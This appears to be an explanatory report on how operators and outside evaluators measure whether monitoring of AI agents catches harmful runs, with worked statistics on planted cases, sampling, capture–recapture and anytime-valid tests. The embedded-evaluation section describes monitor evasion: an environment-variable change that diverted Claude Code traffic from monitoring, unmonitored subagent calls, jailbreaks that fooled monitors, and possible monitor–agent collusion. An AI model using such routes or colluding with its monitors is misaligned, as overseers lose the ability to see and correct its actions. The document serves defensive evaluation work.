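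Too many planted cases could also make reviewers unusually alert. At the invented service, planting 100 in one month would increase the number of harmful runs by half, so it would be better to plant 25 a month for four months. Most of the expense is in writing the cases. Auditing all 100 costs less than $5, and reviewing them takes at most 17 hours.

Someone outside the review team has to keep a list of the planted runs. That person stops a reviewer who is about to suspend an account or call the police over a planted run, and records that the reviewer would have acted. The list also lets the operator remove planted cases from its other statistics. Otherwise, the 25 planted cases a month would raise the invented service's estimate of truly harmful runs from 200 to 225.

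For each case, the operator records whether it reached the log, which trigger selected it, what the auditor decided, whether a person opened it, what that person did, and when each step happened. If only a random draw selected the case, the operator does not count it as a success for the triggers.

If one stage misses a planted case, the case never reaches the later stages, so the operator should pass it on by hand after the test. Otherwise the operator might rewrite the triggers to catch runs that the auditor would then clear.

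### What 90 catches out of 100 mean

If a scheme catches 90 of 100 planted cases, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is about 83% to 94%. Catching 360 of 400 narrows the interval to about 87% to 93%, so the operator has to write four times as many cases to halve its width.

The interval for each kind of harm is much wider. One hundred cases spread evenly over the eight risk categories of OpenAgentSafety come to 12 or 13 per category. Even if the scheme catches all 12 cases in a category, the operator can claim with 95% confidence only that recall there is at least 78%.

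These figures allow for chance but not for a poor choice of cases. Suppose half of the 100 cases are blatant and half are subtle, and the scheme catches 49 of the blatant ones and 30 of the subtle ones, for a score of 79%. If nine in ten real attacks are subtle, the scheme will catch only about 64% of real attacks. Planting more cases in the same proportions would make the wrong figure more precise. The operator can correct the average if it knows the real proportions, but it rarely knows them, so it should publish the two rates separately.

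How the operator generates the cases can matter even more. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the same monitor missed from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks, depending on the method used to generate them. An operator that used only the method with the 0.2% miss rate would think its monitor almost perfect.

### Running a full-monitoring trial

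In a full-monitoring trial, the operator draws a random share of runs and has the auditor read all of them, while the triggers operate as usual. The draw must not depend on what the triggers selected. The operator should also withhold from the auditor which rules fired, because that could influence its verdict. The Purdue auditor normally receives this information, so a trial of that system would need a second reading without it. People then check every flag, and the operator counts how many of the confirmed harmful runs a trigger had selected.

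At the invented service, a 2% trial covers 20,000 runs and costs $956 in tokens. An auditor with 80% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 203 flags, which people could check in 34 hours. If the auditor instead had the false-alarm rate of full auditing in the Purdue test, checking its flags would take more than 390 hours.

The trial would contain only about four harmful runs, of which the auditor would flag about three. If the triggers had selected all three, the operator could claim with 95% confidence only that the triggers select at least 37% of the harmful runs the auditor recognises. To raise that figure from 37% to 95%, the operator would need 59 examples. Collecting them would take about 18 months of 2% trials, and by then the agents and the rules would have changed.

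Trials work much better for common misconduct. If 1.9% of runs contained severe monitor evasion, as in the real coding sessions described earlier, the same 20,000 runs would contain 380 cases, and the auditor would flag about 304. If the triggers had selected 274 of these, the confidence interval for the share they catch would be 86% to 93%. A trial on live traffic also measures how often the triggers fire on ordinary work, as Anthropic's month-long trial of its classifiers did. This measurement doesn't require any harmful runs.

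The result is recall relative to the auditor, because the comparison leaves out any harm the auditor fails to recognise. The Purdue test shows how much this can differ from true recall, which its researchers could measure because they had independent labels. Full auditing caught 66 of the 81 harmful runs, and the tuned system caught 56 of those 66, or 85%. The tuned system's recall across all 81 was 73%.

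In a real trial, the operator can't see the gap. Suppose the invented service audited all its traffic for a month. The auditor recognises 160 of the 200 harmful runs, and the triggers select 144 of those 160, so the triggers' relative recall is 90%. The scheme catches 144 of 200, or 72%. The triggers' recall across all 200 could be anywhere from 72% to 92%, depending on how many of the 40 unrecognised runs they also selected. People can learn that those 40 exist only by reading runs that the auditor did not flag.

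An operator can learn more from a full-monitoring trial by including planted cases. The auditor then reads planted cases that the triggers skipped, which shows whether a better trigger would have been enough to catch them.

### What GovAI found in companies' published tests

Outsiders can't run these tests on the companies that build the most advanced models unless the companies give them access, so most people have to rely on what the companies publish. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 review by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines how AI companies check on their internal agents after the agents have acted. It found published information from only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, and concludes that this is not enough for outsiders to judge how well either company's monitoring works overall.

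Both companies test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are made-up transcripts of harmful things a misaligned agent might do. Anthropic reports how often the monitors flag these transcripts but not how often the transcripts reach a person, and later filters can discard flagged transcripts.

Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50, so those filters discard nearly everything flagged. Because the filters are supposed to pick out the worst transcripts, people should see more than one in 2,000 of the harmful ones. But a small weakness in the filters could undo much of what the monitors achieve.

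Anthropic has reported that its monitors catch more than 80% of synthetic attacks. If the filters kept 95% of those and reviewers recognised 90% of what they saw, people would act on about 68% of attacks. If the filters kept only half, the figure would be 36%, and the published catch rate is compatible with both. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not extensively evaluated its summarisation and human-review stages. Charnock and colleagues add that the company occasionally updates its filters without evaluating the effect on recall.

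GovAI also gives little weight to OpenAI's comparison of its monitor with employees' own reports, because employees may notice only obvious misbehaviour. The comparison leaves out any harm that neither the employees nor the monitor noticed, just as a full-monitoring trial leaves out harm that the auditor doesn't notice.

GovAI recommends that companies do five things:

1. Report the fraction of model outputs that they monitor in each type of deployment.
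2. Report the fraction of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review.
3. Report the fraction of those that reviewers escalate.
4. Report the time between an attack and its detection.
5. Make the synthetic attacks similar to the attacks that a real misaligned agent might attempt.

The first three figures can be multiplied together, like the stages in the table above, provided the coverage figure is for the type of deployment in question. The fifth recommendation is a condition on the second and third, and is probably the hardest to meet. AISI says that showing synthetic attacks are representative of real ones is an unsolved problem.

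The list omits two useful figures: the time from detection to stopping the run, and the false-alarm rate. The listed delay is measured only up to detection, so it would leave out the 2.5 hours OpenAI took to stop the run with the outside chatbot. Without a false-alarm rate, a company could catch nearly every synthetic attack by lowering its threshold for the test, then raise the threshold in daily use because its reviewers can't keep up. It should publish how many flags reviewers receive at the threshold it tested.

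### Testing the claims from inside

Some companies have begun to give outsiders access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators with access much like an employee's try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, by Apollo Research members monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), applies this to the monitoring of agents inside AI companies and proposes six claims, starting with coverage, capability and trust. It concentrates on whether anyone would notice an agent subverting a monitor and whether the company would disclose the incident appropriately, and leaves out measures that contain an agent, such as blocking its actions.

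The coverage claim is that monitors run in every setting where the company uses agents internally. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators send agent traffic through the live system to check whether a monitor reads it, and test whether agents can make their own traffic bypass monitoring. A tester from METR spent three weeks doing this kind of work at Anthropic in March 2026. The tester found that changing one environment variable, a setting that programs can read, made traffic from the coding agent Claude Code appear to come from elsewhere, which made it much less likely to be monitored. A bug also left calls to subagents, the helpers that an agent starts, entirely unmonitored. Reading the company's coverage statistics alone would not have revealed either problem.

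The capability claim is that the monitors would detect a rogue internal deployment, in which agents operate inside the company without its knowledge or permission. Evaluators can attack the live monitors and independently check the developer's reported catch rates and false-alarm rates. At Anthropic, METR's tester found that basic jailbreaks reliably fooled the monitors, even when the monitor had a warning about the attack. Evaluators should also check what the monitors can read. In METR's research, access to an agent's reasoning raised average catch rates from 52% to 80%, so a test that includes the reasoning would overstate how much a monitor catches if it normally works without it.

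The third claim is that the monitors are trusted. Companies often build monitors from their own internal models, and Pistillo and colleagues warn that a monitor may share blind spots with the agents it oversees, or even collude with them. Ordinary planted cases won't necessarily reveal this, because a monitor could catch attacks written by people and still miss those written by a closely related model. Evaluators could have several models write attacks, give all the attacks to monitors from different companies, and check whether any monitor misses unusually many from a model related to it. This test can disprove the claim more easily than it can establish it, because a monitor that colluded only when it judged the stakes to be real would still pass.

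None of these three tests covers human review, the last stage of the pipeline. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators inspect the queues, count how many flagged transcripts the filters discard, and read past incident logs to see whether review came quickly enough to prevent harm. METR's account of its exercise at Anthropic does not mention any assessment of this stage.

OpenAI has since hosted a similar exercise. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, describe three weeks at OpenAI spent mainly estimating what fraction of agent activity the company monitored and assessing whether agents could disable or subvert the monitoring. They had access to the internal code and the monitors' prompts, interviewed about a dozen staff, and found several new vulnerabilities. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces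 that a team of six will work within OpenAI for four months. OpenAI has agreed that the team can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which will help readers judge how far to trust a favourable result.

### When to repeat the tests

A test result applies to the scheme as it was on the day of the test. The operator should repeat the test after any change to the agents' model or tools, the trigger rules, the auditor (including its instructions and threshold), or the filters between the auditor and the reviewers. The exercise at OpenAI assessed the monitoring as it stood on 21 July 2026, and OpenAI was already changing it while the evaluators worked. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessment, with public reports at least quarterly.

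A new model is a reason to retest the scheme, even if nothing else has changed. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Charnock and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's Astra, which is much better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without writing out its reasoning. A trigger or auditor that relies on written reasoning could therefore become less effective even if it hasn't changed.

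Rerunning the same planted cases makes a change easier to detect. If an old version catches 90 of 100 cases and a new version catches 82 of a different 100, a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. If both versions are tested on the same 100 cases, and the new one loses eight and gains none, the probability of a chance difference that large is below 1%. But an operator that keeps tuning its rules on the same cases will eventually overfit them, as happened with the Purdue tuning runs, so it should add new cases each round and retire those it has used for tuning.

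Running the automatic stages on 100 cases costs a few dollars, so the operator can do it before every change goes live. Blind tests of the reviewers take more effort and can run on a regular schedule, with an extra round when a change gives the reviewers many more flags or a different kind of work.

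## Estimating the harmful runs nobody saw

At the Purdue rates, the gate at the invented service flags about 59,000 runs a month, 146 of them harmful, and leaves about 941,000 unflagged. The unflagged runs include another 54 harmful ones, but the operator cannot tell this from its flags. According to *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), no known tool for monitoring language models guarantees a miss rate. The paper describes a way to get such a guarantee from labelled unsafe examples, but the guarantee, like a test with planted cases, covers only harm that resembles the examples.

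To estimate misses in real traffic, an operator has to audit some of the runs that nobody flagged.

### Why checking flags is not enough

Checking flagged runs, however carefully, cannot guarantee that the number of misses is below the total number of unflagged runs. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove this for any filter that selects items for review. A second service could have the same checked flags as the first, but with all 941,000 of its unflagged runs harmful. Any calculation based only on the checked flags would give the same upper limit for both services. To be valid at the second service, that limit must allow for 941,000 misses, so it must allow for as many at the first.

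If m of the N₀ unflagged runs are harmful, a random sample has to include at least a few times N₀/m unflagged runs to be likely to find a harmful one. Without assumptions about where the harm is, no valid method can do much better, even if it uses the results of earlier audits to choose the next run.

### The rule of three

Suppose that the operator audits n random unflagged runs and finds no harm. If a share p of the unflagged runs were harmful, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

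(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if the true rate of harmful runs were higher than 3/n, a random sample of n runs would have less than a 5% chance of containing none.

A clean sample of 3,000 runs costs $143 and limits the rate to 0.1%. That sounds reassuring, but 0.1% of 941,000 is about 940 missed runs, and recall could be as low as

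146 / (146 + 940) = 13%

The limit is weak because harm is rare. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a milder example, in which 1% of all items are relevant and an audit shows that the relevant items the filter misses make up at most 0.5% of all items. The filter could still miss half of the relevant items, which would be a recall of only 50%.

With 54 harmful runs among the unflagged ones, a random sample of 3,000 contains none of them about 84% of the time. An operator that simply scaled up its findings would then report that it had missed nothing, an estimated recall of 100%. If the sample included one harmful run, the operator would estimate 314 missed runs and a recall of 32%. The true recall is 73%, and no possible sample result gives an estimate close to it.

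In *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, Webber (2012) found the same problem in searches for legal evidence. In one of his examples, a search returns 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000 among the 100,000 documents it doesn't return, so recall is 25%. If people check 100 documents from each group, the average estimate is 31%, and about one time in 20 the estimate is 100%. He points out that people who evaluate their own searches have an incentive to keep the sample small, since a small sample is less likely to include a relevant document that the search missed. An operator should therefore publish the lower confidence limit on recall along with the estimate.

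Putting an upper bound of 100 on the number of misses takes about 28,000 clean audits, which cost about $1,340. The table shows what a sample of that size would find if there were actually 54 misses and the auditor made no mistakes.

| Harmful runs in the sample | Chance of this result | Estimated misses | 95% upper limit on misses | Recall is at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 0 | 100 | 59% |
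| 1 | 32% | 34 | 160 | 48% |
| 2 | 26% | 67 | 210 | 41% |
| 3 | 14% | 101 | 260 | 36% |

Only about one sample in five contains no harmful runs. Even with such a sample, the operator can claim only 59% recall, although true recall is 73%.

The last column also assumes that the operator knows how many of its flags are correct, which would mean checking all 59,000. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari suggest sampling the flagged runs too, and combining the lower limit on harmful flagged runs with the upper limit on misses. To keep 95% confidence overall, each limit needs 97.5% confidence. This raises the limit on misses to 124 when a sample of 28,000 is clean. If people checked 5,000 random flags, which takes 833 hours, and found 12 harmful runs, the operator could claim that at least 73 of all the flagged runs were harmful. Recall would then be at least 73/(73 + 124), or 37%.

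An operator that has used a sample to improve its triggers cannot use the same sample to measure how well they work. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari note that even learning whether a filter passed or failed gives its designer some information, so a revised trigger needs a fresh sample.

### When the auditor overlooks harm

A clean sample may contain harmful runs that the auditor did not recognise. If the auditor recognises a share r of the harmful runs it reads, the chance of a finding in each audit is r·p, and the limit becomes

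p ≈ 3 / (r·n)

If r is 80%, the clean sample of 3,000 is consistent with up to about 1,170 missed runs instead of 940, and recall could be as low as 11%. Lowering that upper bound to 100 missed runs would take about 35,000 audits, all of them clean.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same correction to plan sample sizes. To show that fewer than 5% of an AI test's transcripts contain a given flaw, a perfect reviewer needs 59 transcripts in which they find no such flaw, while a reviewer who recognises only half the flaws needs 119.

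An r of 80% is probably too high for unflagged runs, since some went unflagged because an auditor found them hard to judge. In the Purdue test by Zhang and colleagues, full auditing recognised ten of the 22 harmful runs that the gated system missed, or 45%. At that rate, 28,000 clean audits would put the upper limit on missed harmful runs at about 220, and lowering that limit to 100 would take about 62,000 clean audits. The 45% is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 27% to 65%.

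An operator can measure r by giving the auditor planted cases that its scheme missed. The operator could also use another company's model for these audits, since a different model is less likely to repeat the first one's mistakes.

False alarms matter too. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the 28,000 audits would produce about 280 flags, and people would need 47 hours to check them. It is tempting to skip the checking and correct for the errors with a formula from epidemiology, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

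true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

where f is the false-alarm rate. Dobi and colleagues use this correction at Pinterest when false alarms start to matter. It fails when harm is very rare, because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If the operator believed that f was 0.99% when it was really 1%, its estimate would be off by about 120 missed runs, more than twice the true number.

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which estimates how often US police crash reports record harm to pregnant women, avoids this problem by applying the correction only to reports that a text search has already selected. About 78% of those are real cases. According to the paper, the corrected count would be meaningless if only about one report in a thousand were a real case. Harm is far rarer than that among unflagged runs, so people have to check the flags.

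### Sampling near misses

A near miss is an unflagged run that came close to being flagged. With a classifier, it is a run that scored just under the threshold. With the Purdue gate, it could be a run with two suspicious labels instead of the required three, or a run that met all but one of a rule's conditions.

If harm is concentrated among near misses, auditing more of them helps. Suppose 20,000 of the unflagged runs are near misses, and the operator uses 6,000 of its 28,000 audits on near misses and 22,000 on other unflagged runs. As in any stratified sample, it weights each finding by the inverse of its chance of selection, so each harmful near miss it finds counts as 3.3 harmful runs and each other harmful run counts as about 42.

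| Sample of 28,000 | Near misses among the 54 missed runs | Harmful runs found, on average | Typical error in the estimated total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drawn evenly | Any number | 1.6 | 42 |
| 6,000 near misses, 22,000 others | 40 | 12.3 | 26 |
| 6,000 near misses, 22,000 others | 4 | 2.4 | 45 |

The operator finds about eight times as many harmful runs and makes a noticeably better estimate if 40 of the missed runs are near misses, and it loses very little if only four are. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends a similar method for estimating the amount of forbidden content that moderators miss.

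A poor score biases the estimate unless the operator applies the weights and also samples runs that were not near misses. An operator that audited all 20,000 near misses, found 40 harmful runs and assumed the same rate everywhere would estimate about 1,880 misses. An operator that audited only near misses and found four harmful runs might conclude that it had missed only four, when there were 50 more among the other runs. The second mistake is easy to make, because the harm that triggers are worst at detecting often gets a low score.

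Reading near misses also does little to lower the upper limit on the number of harmful runs. If the operator finds no harm in the 22,000 other runs, there could still be about 125 harmful runs among similar runs, however many near misses the operator reads.

*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) points out that an item just above a threshold is less likely to be a real case than one with a score near the maximum. If an operator measures one harm rate for everything above the threshold and another for everything below it, then applies both to next month's traffic, the estimate will be wrong whenever the mix of scores within either group has changed. Using several score bands reduces this error. A change in the traffic can also change the harm rate within a band, so the operator still has to draw new samples.

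### What sampling both sides found in practice

Mohl and colleagues tried this kind of sampling on real transcripts. They built AI scanners to find four kinds of flaw in tests of AI agents, such as leaving the correct answers where the agent can read them. To measure the scanners' recall, they aimed to have people check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each test, then weighted the results. The table gives the figures for the scanner that used GPT-5.4.

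| Flaw | Found among flagged transcripts | Found among unflagged transcripts | Recall without weights | Recall with weights | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent can see the answers | 52 | 10 | 84% | 70% | 58% to 84% |
| Unclear answer format | 14 | 6 | 70% | 25% | 13% to 51% |
| Answers are easy to guess | 18 | 1 | 95% | 93% | 80% to 100% |
| Broken tools | 9 | 1 | 90% | 74% | 42% to 100% |

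People checked a much smaller share of the unflagged transcripts, so weighting cut the estimated recall for unclear answer formats from 70% to 25%.

The intervals are wide because there were few flaws to count. Mohl and colleagues wanted 100 confirmed cases for each kind of flaw and got between 10 and 62. For broken tools, the estimate of missed cases is based on one transcript.

Their figures imply that the flaws occurred in roughly 3% to 20% of transcripts, at least 150 times the rate of harm at the invented service. An operator looking for much rarer harm would need far larger samples to get even these intervals.

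The true recall may also be lower than the estimates. The reviewers of these transcripts could see the scanners' verdicts, which may have made them more inclined to agree. Mohl and colleagues also warn that reviewers may have missed some flaws, since long transcripts full of code are hard to read. An operator that repeats the exercise should hide the scanners' verdicts from its reviewers.

### Capture–recapture

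Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and later making a second catch. If half the fish in the second catch are marked, the first catch probably included about half the fish in the lake.

The same method can combine two detectors of harmful runs. If they correctly flag n₁ and n₂ harmful runs, and m of these are the same, then m/n₂ estimates the share of all harmful runs that the first detector catches. The estimated total is

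n₁ / (m/n₂) = n₁·n₂/m

Suppose that the invented service runs a second classifier on the same traffic, and that it finds 40 harmful runs, 38 of which the gate also flagged. The estimated total is

146 × 40 / 38 = 154

The two detectors together found 148 of the 200 harmful runs. The operator would think it had missed about six runs, when it had actually missed 52.

The formula assumes that the gate catches the same share of the second detector's runs as of all harmful runs. Here it catches 95% of the second detector's 40 runs but 73% of all 200 harmful runs, because both detectors tend to catch the same obvious cases. If the detectors had been independent, the gate would have caught about 29 of the 40, and the estimate would have been about 200.

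If the gate had flagged all 40, the formula would have given a total of 146, implying that the gate had missed nothing. The formula would also imply that OpenAI's monitor missed nothing, because the monitor flagged everything that employees had reported.

Detectors often overlap in this way. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compared two detectors of AI-written text from the same developer. On one test collection, the detector Pangram 4 missed 4% of the texts that the other had identified, but 36% of those that the other had missed. Capture–recapture would estimate Pangram 4's recall at 96%, although it caught only 64% of the texts that the other detector missed. Detectors from different developers also tended to miss the same texts, but less often.

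The method can work well when the two sources fail for different reasons. Theodoro (2026) used it in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* to count actions that auditors could not find because the agents' logs had missed them. He replayed recorded agent sessions while shutting down and restarting the programs that forward the logs. He had three records of what the agents did: two activity logs and the final state of the files and databases. On average, 6.8% of the actions appeared in none of them.

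When Theodoro treated the two activity logs as one source and the final state as the other, the 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 trials. He had excluded another 23 trials for technical faults, and counting them all as failures gives 269 of 300. When he compared only the two activity logs with each other, the interval contained the true number in 10 of 277 trials, and the estimate was low by an average of 54 actions out of roughly 330. The same outages had affected both logs, so their agreement was very weak evidence of how many actions both had missed.

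The estimate can fail without any visible sign. In one simulation, Theodoro made losses a fifth more common among actions that left no trace in the final state. The interval then contained the true number less than a fifth of the time, but was hardly any wider than before. Operators therefore have to judge from how two sources work whether they are independent.

An operator can at least calculate how much dependence would change its answer. In the example, the gate alone found 108 runs, the classifier alone found two, and both found 38. The formula estimates the number that neither found as

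108 × 2 / 38 = 5.7

Theodoro also tried multiplying this number by a factor that allows for dependence between the sources, where 1 means they are independent. A factor of 2 raises the estimated total from 154 to 159, and a factor of 5 raises it to 176. Reaching the true total of 200 takes a factor of about 9. In half of Theodoro's trials, the factor needed was between 0.83 and 1.29, but two classifiers trained on similar examples could easily be much more dependent than his sources were. If the second detector finds nothing new, the estimate is zero whatever the factor.

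A random sample would be a better second source to compare with the gate, because chance determines which runs are in it, but a 1% sample contains only about two harmful runs. The operator therefore has to choose between a second source that is too small and one that probably misses many of the same harmful runs as the gate. Capture–recapture is most useful for detecting poor recall, which is evident if the second detector finds many harmful runs that the gate missed. Finding few would not show that recall is good.

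### Looking at the results more than once

The rule of three assumes that the operator first decides on the sample size, then draws one sample and reports the result. In practice, audit results arrive every day, and people check the running total and stop when it seems good enough, or start again after a bad result.

Suppose that the gate misses 100 harmful runs every month. The operator audits 28,000 unflagged runs each month and plans to announce that the gate misses fewer than 100 as soon as a sample contains no harmful runs. The chance of such a sample is just under 5% in any one month, but the chance of getting at least one in a year is about 45%. Each month's calculation is correct, but the operator is likelier to make a false announcement because it waits for a favorable month to report.

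Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking an ordinary significance test as the sample grows is certain to get a false positive eventually. An anytime-valid method keeps the false positive rate within its set limit however often people check and whenever they stop.

Zhou and colleagues build theirs from bets. The operator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the claim that it wants to disprove, for example that the gate misses at least 100 runs a month. If it bets that the number is 50, each audit multiplies the stake by

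P(result, if 50 are missed) / P(result, if 100 are missed)

A clean audit multiplies the stake by about 1.000053, and a harmful run halves it. If the gate misses 100 or more harmful runs, the bet is fair or unfavourable, so the stake does not grow on average and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. An operator whose stake reaches 20 can reject the claim that the gate misses 100 or more with 95% confidence, even after checking the stake every day.

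In this example, that takes about 56,400 clean audits, plus another 13,000 for each harmful run found. The rule of three needs only 28,000 because it amounts to betting that there are no missed runs. A single finding then reduces the stake to zero, and the operator cannot recover it by drawing another sample. The more cautious bet requires more audits at the start but lets the operator continue after a finding.

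The test can still be expensive. With 54 missed runs a month, the stake would take roughly 220,000 audits to reach 20, costing more than $10,000, because 54 is too close to 100 for the difference to show quickly. The operator could spread the audits over several months, but it would then be testing the rate over that whole period, and would have to start again with new data if it changed the gate.

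A simpler anytime-valid method gives an interval at every sample size. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) puts the margin of error after n observations at

b_n = √( ln(2/δ_n) / 2n ), with δ_n = 6δ/(π²n²)

where δ is the total allowed chance of error, such as 5%. Each look uses up a small part of that allowance, and the parts add up to δ even if the looks never end. This is practical for measuring something common, such as how often agents skip a check. After 28,000 audits the margin is 2.1 percentage points, which for the unflagged runs means almost 20,000 runs, so it is useless for harm this rare.

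Zhou and colleagues designed their method for a different task, finding a group of inputs on which an AI system performs badly. The auditor can choose each case after seeing the earlier results. In their experiments, the group had to make up at least 5% of inputs, so the method would not suit a search for 200 harmful runs in a million. It would suit an operator who plants cases to test whether its scheme is weak on some kind of harm, since the operator can plant more wherever the early results look poor. In a simulation with exam questions, an auditor that already knew where the weakness was needed about 15 to 25 cases to prove it.

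The audits also test the opposite claim, that the auditor's search will eventually find a weak group, and a system passes if the evidence contradicts it. However, auditors that followed a fixed sampling plan often passed systems with a weak group because they rarely sampled from that group. The statistics were still correct, because the test covered only what that auditor's search would find. Passing therefore shows that a system has no weak group only if the auditor would have found one.
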